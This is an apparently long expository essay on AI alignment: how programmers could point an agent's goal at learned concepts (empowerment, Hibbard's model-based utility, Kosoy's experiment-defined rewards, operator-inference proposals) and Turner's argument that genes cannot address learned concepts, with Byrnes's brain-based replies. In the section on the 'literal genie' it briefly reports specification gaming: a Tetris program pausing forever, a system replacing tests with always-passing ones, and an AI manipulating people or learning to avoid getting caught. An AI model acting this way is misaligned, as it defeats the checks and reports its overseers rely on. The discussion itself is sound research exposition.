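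$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S) = \max_{p(a)} \left[ H(S) - H(S \mid A) \right]$$

Here $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about $S$ in bits, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions at random. The agent doesn't have to choose actions in the way that gives the maximum, since the formula measures only what it could do.

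In a deterministic world, the action settles the outcome, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and only $H(S)$ is left to maximise. It is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, which gives

$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2(\text{number of reachable states})$$

Four reachable states therefore give 2 bits, and one gives 0. Salge and colleagues use a maze as an example. The agent can step north, south, east or west or stay put, and if it walks into a wall it doesn't move. Next to a single wall, it can reach four squares in one step, including its own. Walled in on all four sides, it can reach only one. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death.

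*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why the formula takes a maximum. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, and 99 of them lead to one state while the last leads to another. If the agent picked actions uniformly, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits. But the agent can choose between two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent which maximises empowerment won't seek the state its designers want unless that state happens to be highly empowered. For example, an agent meant to guard a sapling in a corner of the maze would leave for the open floor.

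Empowerment seems a natural candidate for a privileged goal, meaning one that fixed code can install much more reliably than most, because its formula is the same for every agent. But somebody has to decide what counts as $S$. The table applies the one-step formula to a maze of this kind with three choices of $S$, assuming that the agent can't affect the elms in one step.

| Agent's surroundings | $S$ is its square | $S$ is its east–west position | $S$ is whether the elms are alive |
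|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Wall to the north | 2 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Wall to the east | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Walls on all sides | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If $S$ is the agent's square, the two single walls reduce its empowerment equally, but if $S$ records only the agent's east–west position, the northern wall doesn't reduce it at all. The programmers could also use the raw camera image, but then a television remote would be very empowering, since it lets the agent produce many different images. They would probably prefer to use the state of the trees, but that again requires a function from the learned model to trees.

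Definitions differ on this point. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) uses the agent's observation at a future time, while *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the whole trajectory of states. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, include a matrix that selects which parts of the state count. When they simulated a flock of 125 agents and set this matrix to select each agent's heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In earlier work by other researchers, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach formed a single aligned group. This suggests that the choice of sensor matters a lot, but the two models also differ in other ways, and Shah and colleagues didn't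 rerun the same flock with a different sensor.

An agent can also be programmed to maximise another agent's empowerment. In one simulation, two pendulums shared an elastic tendon. When one agent worked to empower the other, the second could swing upright in many cases where it would have failed alone. This sounds closer to a goal that people would want an AI to have, but the code had to specify which agent to help, which is easy in a simulation where the agents are numbered. A robot meant to empower a human would have to find the human's actions and states in its world model.

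### Utility over the model's inferred history

Hibbard wanted a goal that refers to the world and not to the sensors. He noticed that he was content about his dogs while they were out of sight, because he believed that they were resting in the kitchen. His judgement came from a mental model that he had built from observations. He proposed that an AI should work the same way, by first inferring the program $q$ that best explains its history $h$ and then computing utility from that program's internal states:

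$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of internal states. If the utility function $u_q$ counts trees in $z$, putting a photograph of a tree in front of the lens doesn't raise the utility, as long as the model represents it as a photograph.

Hibbard gives two small examples. In the first, the environment has three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which run through a fixed cycle of seven configurations, except that $s$ has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value at each step. The agent can see $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and it scores 1 whenever its guess matches $r$. It can also overwrite its own readings, which gives it a simple delusion box, but it leaves them alone because it would otherwise lose track of the cycle and guess less accurately. In the second example, the agent scores an average of 0.875 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it deludes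 itself.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. Both examples reward the agent for tracking something it can't influence, whereas a goal about trees would reward it for changing the world. He also notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep looking.

The programmers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned $q$, so they can't refer to $r$ by name. Hibbard's code instead contains a specification, "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent looks for a match in its finished model. This works because the agent learns a model with exactly three variables and observes two of them. A program in Hibbard's appendix tried all 1,458 candidates of the simplest suitable form, and only the true rules fit the data. In a network whose state is 4,096 unlabelled numbers, the same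 specification would match far too much.

For real environments, Hibbard suggests specifications made of text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. In his example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent must recognise both John Smith and health. He assumes that the code includes an algorithm for matching specifications to the model, but he doesn't provide one. For the park, this algorithm would be the missing function `g`. If the algorithm finds no match, the agent either fails or keeps learning, since it may find one later.

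Hibbard also proves that, under certain assumptions, the agent won't choose to rewrite its utility function. The agent would then keep the specification, but he expects that what it matches in the learned model may change as the agent revises that model.

The programmers might supply the recognition rule through labelled examples. Demski considers a version in which people show an AI examples of building bridges, and a classifier learns to recognise them from the state of the world model. The classifier should then reject a video of a bridge, because the world model represents a screen and no bridge. If the AI's ontology shifts, it can retrain the classifier on the old examples. But the rule "situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system" fits the examples at least as well as the intended rule. More negative examples can't rule it out, because a counterexample would have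 to be labelled both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building.

As a fix, Demski suggests having people judge made-up cases, including worlds where nobody is around to label anything. For this to work, the AI would have to explain what is in its model in terms people understand.

### Rewards defined by an experiment

Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) is about goals whose achievement the agent usually can't observe. For instance, Alice in Dominica can donate money to prevent malaria in Africa and never see the result. If the reward were a function of the hidden state, no evidence could decide between hypotheses that disagree only about the reward, which is the problem mentioned earlier.

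Kosoy defines a state by its observable consequences, meaning the probabilities of everything the agent might see under every course of action it could take. Two states with the same consequences count as one. A reward function on these states has to be continuous, and the reward of a mixture of states has to be the average of their rewards, weighted by probability. For example, a 50–50 mixture of two states gets the simple average of their rewards.

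Kosoy proves that every such reward corresponds to an experiment. There is a policy $\pi$ that eventually stops, and a bounded function $f$ of what the agent sees along the way, such that the reward of a state $\theta$ is

$$r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[f(\text{history}) \mid \theta, \pi]$$

The agent doesn't have to run the experiment every time. Kosoy imagines an AI that uses levers on the outside of a closed box to make paperclips inside it. Opening the box's shutter shows the AI how it is doing but also ruins the paperclips, so the AI opens it occasionally to learn how the levers work and otherwise keeps it closed.

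This improves on Hibbard's specifications because actions and observations keep their meaning however the agent's model changes, so the goal is defined in every ontology from the start. But $\pi$ and $f$ now have to contain the recognition rule. For trees, the experiment might be to walk behind the hill, drill into whatever is there and look for rings. The programmers would have to write all of this, including how to recognise rings, in terms of motor commands and camera frames. They would also need an experiment that a well-made fake couldn't pass.

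Kosoy leaves open how to turn a goal stated in one ontology into a reward of this kind. One option is to choose the simplest reward function that agrees with the original goal wherever that goal applies. De Blanc's translation method might not produce a valid reward function.

Goals that outlast the agent also pose a difficulty. If death means receiving the same signal forever, every death is the same state and has the same reward. A bodyguard robot that died taking a bullet would then get the same reward whether or not the person it protected survived. Kosoy discusses ways around this, including an outside adviser who can recommend the sacrifice.

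A good experiment helps only if the agent chooses to run it. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) point out in *Beyond Optimism* that popular exploration methods rely on optimism about what the agent hasn't tried. When an action's reward isn't observable, trying it doesn't resolve the uncertainty, and an optimistic agent can settle into poor behaviour without exploring further.

### Telling the system to find out what somebody wants

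The programmers could avoid describing trees by making the system's goal whatever a particular person wants. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, develops this idea for one person, called the operator. The AI first trains a world model purely to predict observations. Two programs then search the model. The "Agentometer", together with a program that recognises the operator, estimates how the operator would act in different circumstances. The "Utiliscope" turns these estimates into a probability distribution over utility functions on sequences of latent states. A planner then looks for actions that score well under this distribution.

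In simplified form, if the operator's policy is $\pi$, a utility function $U$ gets probability

$$P(U) \propto 2^{-K(U)} \times \frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi'}\left[\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi'] \geq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]\right]}$$

where $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ and $\pi'$ is a random policy. The formula favours utility functions that are simple and that the operator is good at satisfying.

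Suppose the operator is a gardener, and consider two explanations of the gardener's behavior, with invented numbers. "Wants the trees to live" takes 10 bits to describe, and one random policy in a thousand would do as well as the gardener. "Wants to make exactly these movements" takes 40 bits, and only one random policy in a million would do as well. The first explanation scores $2^{-10} \times 1{,}000$, or about 1, and the second scores less than a millionth. If the gardener sometimes forgets to water, the formula gives a lower estimate of the gardener's competence, so forgetting doesn't have to be part of the goal.

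The formula also handles Armstrong's example of a person who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for it. Nearly every random policy would serve that goal better than the person does, so the fraction is close to 1 and the explanation gets no boost. This works only because the formula assumes that people are competent. According to the proposal, real people may be bad at pursuing the goals they would endorse, so the formula might yield a simple goal that they would reject.

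The length of "wants the trees to live" also depends on the AI's ontology. The goal takes few bits to specify if the model has a convenient variable for trees, and possibly thousands if it doesn't. The proposal lists this as a risk, since a preference for simplicity in a strange ontology could favour strange goals.

According to the proposal, the method succeeds only if the designers have correctly specified the human operator in the world model and pointed to it. The formula can assign a goal to anything that behaves like an agent, and the proposal warns that chess programs, thermometers and evolution may look more competent than people and have simpler goals. It also says that nobody knows, even in principle, how to identify all the computations represented in a neural network's world model. The code would have to identify them and then replace the operator's policy with random ones to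 compute the fraction. So far the proposal's team has tried the method only on a very small example with few possible policies, goals and environments.

PreDCA, an earlier proposal by Kosoy, narrows the search to agents that are causally responsible for the AI's existence. This kind of pointer seems promising because it describes the operator by their relation to the AI rather than by their appearance. But evolution and the programmers' parents are also causes of the AI, so a further test would have to exclude them.

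Demski compares these planners with approval-directed agents, which choose each action according to whether a person would approve of it. A planner needs a definition of how much the person likes a plan, and it can often score well by manipulating the person. An approval-directed agent avoids some of this manipulation because it doesn't plan ahead to win approval later. But its designers have to trust its model of the person's judgement, and it may be less competitive than systems that do plan ahead. It also needs a pointer. If approval means pressing a button, the goal is a sensor reading again, and if it means what the person would think, the code has to find the person in the world model.

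### Why code brings back the literal genie

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people will again worry that an AI would follow its instructions literally and ignore their obvious intention. Many people now find this worry dated because chatbots usually understand what users mean. Byrnes thinks language models get most of their competence from imitating human text, and that human-like desires and habits come along with it. He expects future AI to be more like a brain and to get its desires from a reward function. Programmers write reward functions in a language such as Python, and training would shape the AI's desires around what the code computes, regardless of what the programmers meant.

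Existing systems provide small examples. One program that played Tetris paused the game forever so that it would never lose. A system that gets points for code that passes tests can replace the tests with ones that always pass. (Goals stated in natural language are a separate case, since the system has to learn the language first.)

One objection is that developers could train a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and use it as the reward function. Developers of language models do something similar when they train on human feedback. Byrnes replies that training on human feedback only nudges a model that already behaves in roughly human ways, and often includes a penalty for changing it too much. In the systems he expects, reward would have to build the behaviour from scratch. He thinks such strong optimisation would find flaws in the classifier, and the AI would learn to avoid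 getting caught rather than to avoid bad behaviour.

Much of this depends on his forecast that powerful AI will learn mainly from reward and not from imitation. He thinks current language models are less of a concern, but become more concerning as developers train them more heavily on completing tasks. Even a well-written reward function might not be enough, because an agent usually plans with its own learned estimate of what is rewarding, which can be wrong about plans it has never tried.

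Byrnes expects the source code of such an AI to have an empty slot marked "reward function", and he claims nobody knows what to put there to keep the AI from trying to kill everyone. But he thinks a solution is possible, and that it will look more like readable code than a trained classifier. He cites the human genome as a precedent, because he believes it builds compassion and respect for social norms into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of Python.

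## The argument that a genome cannot address learned concepts

Byrnes cites the genome as a precedent, but a genome has the same handicap as the programmers in the park. Even so, most people grow up afraid of death, attached to their families and angry at cheats. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that genes probably don't wire in these reactions directly.

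### Turner's premises

Turner starts with an AI that is supposed to value trees, then replaces the programmers with a genome and the trees with death. He doesn't number his steps, but they go roughly like this:

1. People learn abstract concepts such as death, cheating and family. These concepts are probably in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where the connections probably start out random.
2. A learned concept doesn't form at a predictable neural address, meaning a set of neurons that genes could specify in advance. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
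3. A circuit that genes lay down in advance can respond to a concept only if it connects to the neurons that encode it, so it needs an address.
4. Genes therefore can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid.

Turner uses "detect" to mean that the circuit fires when the person is thinking about death and doesn't fire otherwise. He accepts that genes indirectly shape the whole adult brain, just as programmers shape a trained network by choosing the algorithm and the data, but this alone doesn't provide a detector. He applies the same reasoning to circuits that would detect a sunk cost, a scam or another person's higher status. It also applies to a circuit that would detect an ontology shift, such as learning that animals are made of cells, and then repair the person's values.

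Turner finds the argument cleaner if the cortex learns from scratch, starting with random connections, but he thinks concepts could be out of the genome's reach even if it doesn't.

He makes an exception for the senses. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places, so genes could connect a crude detector for cute faces to them and have it trigger reward. The programmers could similarly connect a crude detector to the camera's output.

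Turner infers that genes hardcode fairly simple things, such as the brain's learning architecture, its reward systems and settings for how each region learns. These are simple compared with something like a status detector, just as the code for training a network is simple compared with the finished network. He admits that if no inborn circuit responds to thoughts about people, it is unclear why nearly everyone ends up caring about others.

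### Three possibilities

Turner says that at least one of the following must be true:

- People can overcome this obstacle in AI, and the genome is an example of how.
- The genome overcomes it in some way that people can't copy for AI.
- The genome can't directly address the vast majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

Turner favours the last possibility, and thinks that either it or the first would be enormous news for AI alignment. If genes reach learned concepts by a method people can copy, developers could use it to write the tree goal before training. If genes don't reach them, people's concern for one another must have grown out of simple rewards and a lot of learning, and Turner expects that developers could shape an AI's values in a similar way without having to locate its concepts. The remaining possibility, that genes reach learned concepts by a method people can't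 copy, would be much less useful. The method might depend on evolution's vast number of tries, for example, and developers of very capable AI may get only a few.

The logic is hard to dispute, because genes either address most of these concepts or they don't, and if they do, people either can copy the method or can't. But the last possibility covers only "the vast majority" of concepts, so it allows exceptions. If genes addressed only three concepts out of a thousand, it would be true, but one of the three might be "other people", and a hardcoded detector could still explain why people are kind. One commenter said that the first and last possibilities both seemed partly true.

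### Looking in the same relative place

Turner considers the objection that concepts might form in predictable places relative to one another. The primary visual cortex learns to detect edges, a nearby region learns shapes, and eventually the brain builds a concept of a person out of shapes. If this layout is much the same in everyone, genes could connect a circuit to the place where the person concept usually forms.

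A commenter developed this idea with an analogy to geometry. If genes encode roughly how far apart concepts will be, those distances determine the whole map except for its rotation. Low-level concepts, such as something hot touching your elbow, form in known places, which would determine the rotation too.

Turner answers that people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain, which suggests that their concept of a person is in a different place relative to their other concepts. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss it, and blind people would lose whatever that circuit contributes to caring about others. But they care about others as much as anyone. He concludes that the circuit either doesn't exist or isn't an important cause of caring about people.

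Turner considers this decisive, but the commenter didn't. Differences in the brain's physical layout might not affect the concept of a person or the circuit that reads it, and nobody knows enough about how the layout relates to the computation to tell. Turner's argument also assumes that a single circuit makes people care about others. If genes built one circuit that relies on vision and another that relies on voices, blind people could still care about others without the visual one, and it could still matter in everyone else.

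Turner acknowledges that checking a location is only one way to build such a detector. He thought evolution might have produced some other kind, given enough time, but gave this a probability of less than 4%.

### How his estimate changed

After a conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, Turner raised his estimate to about 8%. The new figure was for the probability that genes reach "several interesting mental events", a slightly different claim from the original one about a detector for thoughts of other people. He still thought it highly implausible that genes reach most such events.

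In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of a debate from the 1950s about animal behaviour. Konrad Lorenz had attributed the pecking of newly hatched chicks to innate forces. Daniel Lehrman replied that calling a behaviour innate does not help us understand how it develops, and pointed to research by Kuo that traced pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. This is a good reason to study how a behaviour develops even after calling it innate, but it is weaker evidence about what genes can do, because the inside of an egg is much the same for every chick, and genes could depend on it to produce pecking every time.

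In October 2024 Turner raised the figure from 3% to 30%. His reason was gradient routing, a method for controlling where a neural network learns things. Training normally uses a gradient to adjust each weight, and any example can change any part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes applying a mask to the gradient, with the mask chosen according to the example. In most of the paper's applications the mask consists of ones, which let the gradient through, and zeros, which block it. The network still computes its output as usual, but each example can change only the parts that its mask leaves open.

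In the park, programmers could label the video frames that contain trees and let those frames change only one region of the network, say the part that produces 100 of its 4,096 numbers. Contrary to the argument, they would then know before training started roughly where in the network to look for trees. They still wouldn't know how those 100 numbers encode trees. The method also requires labels, which in a brain would have to come from some inborn signal.

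Turner therefore says the method offers only coarse localisation. He also says it isn't clear that genes can or do route learning to particular areas of the cortex. The change in the estimate is large given that nobody has shown the mechanism to exist in brains, but it makes sense if the low estimate mostly reflected how hard it was to imagine such a mechanism.

### Direct and indirect access

Ngo also complained that a method Turner calls roundabout could be described as specifying the concept directly, so he found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Turner's views or only with the wording. Turner pointed to his definition of a circuit that fires when the person thinks about death and not otherwise, but conceded that it might leave some room for doubt. He kept the title, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, although he recognised that it was an inference stated as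 fact.

In another exchange he explained that he wouldn't call something directly specified just because everyone reliably learns it. For example, nearly every sighted person develops edge detectors, but in his view genes specify only a learning process that produces them when a brain receives ordinary visual input.

The harder cases for the argument are mechanisms that pick out a learned concept without knowing its address. In one commenter's deliberately crude example, genes store the equivalent of ten pictures of trees. Once the brain has formed, a search finds the neuron that responds most strongly to those pictures and connects it to reward. This would work wherever the tree neuron was, so the premise that a circuit needs an address would be false, or at least the circuit could find the address later.

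The commenter thought genes could pick out death in the same way, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. Quintin Pope, who developed many of these ideas with Turner, disagreed. He said children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't a long sleep, whereas an inborn aversion should appear as soon as they acquire the concept. He also thought the fear of death needs no special explanation, since death obviously interferes with everything else people want. As an example of an aversion evolution never prepared him for, he said he would hate for his arm to turn into a balloon animal.

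The commenter replied that a rough match would be enough. People can disagree about ghosts as long as their concept of death implies that a dead lion can't kill them. He granted that fear of death might come from other fears, but thought some of those were also quite abstract.

Turner didn't rule out such a search, but he compared it to alignment proposals that nobody can immediately refute and that would probably fail if tried. He gave a 4–8% probability that such methods, including ones he hadn't thought of, explain a significant portion of human mental events. So the numbered argument rules out only a circuit with a fixed address. Turner's wider conclusion depends on his judgement that indirect methods are unlikely to work, which people can reasonably dispute.

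Another suggestion was that genes could build a face detector, store the face that a baby sees most often and connect it to reward. Turner accepted that genes could do this but doubted that it would locate the concept of family. The detector would respond to a mother's face but might not respond when someone thinks about a sister who lives abroad. It would be useful to a baby, but like the programmers' detector for green blobs, it isn't a pointer to the learned concept.

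A later review called the post influential but confused, arguing that older brain circuits could connect to learned concepts through signals from inside the body. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that such connections give genes access to abstract concepts.

Some commenters wanted to replace the direct/indirect distinction with something measurable. One proposed writing the brain as $f(g, e)$, where $g$ is the genome and $e$ is the environment. If $h$ is some property of the brain, such as how strongly it fears death, we can compare

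$$I(g;\, h(f(g,e))) \quad \text{and} \quad I(e;\, h(f(g,e)))$$

where $I$ is mutual information, as in the definition of empowerment. This shows how much differences in genes and differences in environments tell us about the property. It doesn't show how genes produce the property, and it can even miss that they do. If everyone had the same genes for a fear-of-death circuit, those genes would contribute nothing to the first quantity, because something that never varies carries no information.

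Another commenter suggested asking whether a genetic change could alter how people think about seeking power without affecting anything else. If so, genes would have precise control over that concept, even if the mechanism were indirect. Pope replied that he and Turner care about the mechanism because they want one that developers could adapt for AI.

### Miller's objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticised the argument in October 2022. His main target was shard theory, Turner and Pope's view that human values are rules of thumb learned from crude inborn rewards. Miller thinks this is too close to the idea that the mind starts as a blank slate.

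He first objects that genes never have to scan an adult brain. Genetic variants build slightly different brains, and the variants that build better-working brains spread. If genes couldn't produce a trait without scanning it, he argues, they couldn't produce a spine or a retina either. Pope replies that the argument is about how a fixed circuit can connect to a learned concept during a person's life, and doesn't deny that selection can favour people who avoid death. This weakens the comparison with a spine, because a growing spine doesn't have to find neurons whose role depends on what its owner has learned.

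Miller's other objection is that human values are heritable. He cites a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Studies also find moderate heritability for political, religious and moral values. Heritability often rises with age, and for intelligence it goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller thinks shard theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that genes set up a few rewards before birth and the rest comes from experience.

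Byrnes, whose work on the brain influenced shard theory, replied that he finds twin studies compelling and sees no conflict between them and the argument. In his example, Alice has an inborn reward function that makes authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she grows up without hearing any, so she isn't an authoritarian child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and is more likely to find the ideas that suit her. The heritability of authoritarianism would then rise with age even though no gene refers to it. Genes can also change the reward function later in life, as when sex drive increases at puberty.

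Byrnes makes a similar point about ordinary likes. Someone may like a brand of chocolate, a river, a neighbour and 5,000 other things without having a separate gene for each. Genes affect taste and the sense of beauty, and experience turns these into specific likes. He estimates that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

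Miller also argued that genes influence structure throughout the cortex, which seems to contradict the idea that its connections start out random. Byrnes agrees that the large-scale wiring is mostly or entirely inborn, but says the fine detail still has to be learned. Similarly, the designers of an image-recognition network decide which layers connect, but its weights start out random. Most people may even store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps to within a millimetre, but Byrnes finds it implausible that the same individual neurons are involved. He leaves open the possibility that genes make people afraid of death in a more indirect way that involves learning.

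### What heritability measures

Byrnes's reply works because heritability is about differences between people:

$$\text{heritability} = \frac{\text{variance due to genetic differences}}{\text{total variance in the trait}}$$

A twin study's result depends on the population and its environment. Nearly everyone is born with two feet, and most people with fewer lost one to an accident or another environmental cause. The number of feet therefore has a heritability close to zero, even though genes build feet. Similarly, if everyone had an identical inborn circuit for detecting thoughts of death, a twin study wouldn't reveal it.

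A trait can also be highly heritable even when no gene refers to it. Playing basketball seems to be heritable, probably in large part because height is. Turner doubts that genes hardcode mathematical ability, since our ancestors had little use for it. Genes could instead affect how well certain brain regions learn.

Suppose the time people in a noisy town spend among trees has a variance of 10, of which 5 comes from genes that affect how unpleasant they find noise (the numbers are invented). The heritability is then 0.5. These genes affect hearing, and people who dislike noise learn that the park is quiet, so the genes influence time spent among trees without locating anyone's concept of a tree. In a quiet town, the same genes would make no difference to that time, and its heritability would be zero.

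Heritability is good evidence that genes substantially influence human values, which Pope never denied. His rough guess is that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait. To show that genes address a concept, Miller would need evidence about the mechanism.

Miller has another argument that relies less on heritability. He says animals reliably respond to predators, mates and offspring, so evolution must have found ways to make them track these things. He mentions jumping spiders, whose extra eyes detect predators behind them. But Turner's argument allows for detectors built on the senses, like these eyes.

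Turner also doubts that a list of successes can show how many learned concepts genes can reach. He imagines frogs that learn that a certain underwater current is deadly, although they can't see or feel how it differs from other currents. Genes might have no way to make the frogs avoid it. A biologist would notice the dangers the frogs do avoid and never think to count this one. The same difficulty affects Turner's own claim, because cases where genes fail to reach a concept are hard to find.

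## Proposed mechanisms for tying innate drives to learned concepts

Turner's argument is strongest against a circuit that needs a concept's location specified in advance. Steven Byrnes, Jacob Cannell and Jan Kulveit have each suggested how a brain could manage without that information. In all their proposals, genes build a signal that works from birth, and learning connects it to concepts that form later. The proposals differ on where the signal comes from and how long the brain needs it.

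### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with random connections and comes to hold everything a person knows about the world. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits directly. It contains the inborn drives, which make food good when you are hungry and pain bad. Byrnes compares these drives to the reward function in reinforcement learning.

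In the *Two subsystems* chapter of his online *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes asks why human and squirrel cortexes each learn to do things useful to their own species if both run similar learning algorithms. His deliberately simplified answer is that a human brainstem sends out reward for high social status, while a squirrel's does so for burying nuts in autumn. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his account a remarkable synthesis of the literature. The essay's writer was already sympathetic, though, and had suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex.

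To reward social status, the Steering Subsystem needs information about status, which the Learning Subsystem holds in unlabelled form. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. For example, you might react quite differently to hearing that Xiu thinks you're cute than to hearing that Fang does. Knowing which region of the cortex is active wouldn't help distinguish the two thoughts, because both consist of much the same kinds of data. In a later chapter, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes adds that a full explanation can't just say the brain will learn the connection, because a learning algorithm needs an error signal or a reward, and the explanation has to include how the brain calculates it.

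### Training a predictor on a crude cue

Byrnes set out his answer in a November 2024 post, which he has since revised, and a 2026 preprint, both titled *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. His answer begins with crude detectors in the Steering Subsystem. One might make the heart race when something small skitters across the field of view. It will also respond to centipedes and harmless spiders, and miss a venomous spider that sits still. Genes can build a detector like this because it works on visual input at a known location, as Turner accepts.

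The detector doesn't explain why people get nervous when someone tells them there's a spider behind them. To explain this, Byrnes adds a "short-term predictor", a small learning circuit that takes its inputs from the Learning Subsystem and its training signal from the Steering Subsystem. Whenever the detector goes off, the training signal pushes the predictor to respond to whatever is active in the Learning Subsystem at the time. Genes lay down the connection that carries the predictor's output back to the Steering Subsystem. The inputs can stay unlabelled because genes only need to specify where the output goes.

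The simplest predictor is linear. Let $x$ be the list of activities in the Learning Subsystem, $w$ the predictor's weights and $s$ the training signal. The output $y$ and the update are

$$y = w \cdot x, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(s - y)\,x$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the output was too low, the rule raises the weights on whatever was active, and if it was too high, the rule lowers them. (Byrnes guesses, with low confidence, that the amygdala learns something closer to a two-layer network.)

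Suppose that $x$ has just two entries, one active for spiders and one for the basement. A real list would be far longer, and nothing in the predictor would mark which entry was which. With $\eta = 0.5$ and both weights starting at zero, learning might go like this:

| Event | $x$ | $s$ | Output $y$ | New weights (spider, basement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the basement | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
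| Basement, no spider | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Spider in the garden | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Basement, no spider | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.125) |

If someone now mentions a spider, the spider entry becomes active without visual input, and the output is 0.75. Imagining a shed full of spiders also activates the entry, so a plan to clear out the shed feels unpleasant before the person opens the door. In this way, an inborn reaction to moving shapes can influence plans.

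If the rule ran all the time, it would soon undo what it had learned. The detector doesn't fire when a person imagines a spider, so $s = 0$, and one update would cut the spider weight from 0.75 to 0.375. Byrnes describes two ways to prevent this. In "defer-to-predictor mode", the predictor's output triggers the reaction by itself. The reaction then matches the prediction, so there is no error to learn from. The Steering Subsystem can also set the learning rate to zero whenever the person isn't paying attention to what they see.

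Suppose a spider runs past while you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift. If the daydream continued, the rule would attach the fright to it, raising the weight on Taylor Swift from 0 to 0.5. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing your attention onto the spider, so that thoughts about the spider replace the daydream and the predictor learns from them instead.

A commenter on Turner's post offers a simpler account of why people fear spiders. According to the commenter, researchers have moved away from the idea of an inborn fear and towards the idea that the visual system pays extra attention to spider-like shapes. This would make people more likely to learn to fear those shapes after a bad experience. On this account, genes direct attention but don't supply a training signal for fear, whereas on Byrnes's account they do both.

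### Compassion, from a face to a feeling

Other people's feelings are a harder case than spiders, because no sense organ detects them. In Byrnes's account, this is roughly what happens when you see your friend Zoe in pain:

1. A crude detector in your brainstem responds to her face. This switches on a flag that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of your own species.
2. Your attention turns to Zoe. For a fraction of a second, it also turns away from the sensations in your own body.
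3. Your cortex contains learned models of bodily feelings. These normally have to fit the signals from your body, but for that moment they settle into whatever fits the rest of your thoughts. Your thoughts are about Zoe, so the models represent pain.
4. A predictor that learned from your own pleasure and displeasure takes these models as input, and its output is displeasure.
5. A circuit in the Steering Subsystem combines the displeasure with the flag. The result is a signal that somebody else seems to be suffering.
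6. Another inborn variable tracks whether the person is a friend or an enemy. If Zoe is a friend, her suffering feels bad to you and you want it to stop. If she is an enemy, it feels good.

Byrnes calls the process in steps 3 and 4 a transient empathetic simulation. Unlike what people usually mean by empathy, it is always quick and involuntary, and it can lead to cruelty as well as kindness. He also thinks that physiological arousal scales the reaction up or down, so your boss's feelings affect you more than your neighbour's. A simplified formula for how good or bad you feel is

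$$v = a \times f \times p$$

where $a$ is your arousal, $f$ runs from $-1$ for an enemy to $+1$ for a friend, and $p$ is how pleased the other person seems. With invented values of $a = 1$, $f = 0.8$ and $p = -0.5$, you feel $-0.4$. If Zoe were an enemy with $f = -0.8$, you would feel $+0.4$, which is schadenfreude.

The predictor in step 4 must not learn during the simulation, because your own body isn't in pain and the training signal would be zero. If the output for Zoe's pain started at 0.8 and depended on a single active input, the linear rule would reduce it to 0.4, then to 0.2. You would soon feel nothing when your friends got hurt. To prevent this, Byrnes proposes that the predictor learns only while you are paying attention to your own body.

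The proposal also needs a separate predictor for how encounters with Zoe affect you. If she is a tyrannical boss, this predictor will learn to raise your arousal when she appears, even if she is relaxed. The Steering Subsystem can then get separate information about your feelings and hers.

Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want to be liked. Someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you, and the eye contact triggers the circuit. The circuit is therefore especially active when you sense how somebody feels about you, and you learn to want those feelings to be good. This doesn't require an inborn detector for the thought "Zoe admires me". Byrnes published two follow-up posts about these drives in November 2025, calling them "Sympathy Reward" and "Approval Reward".

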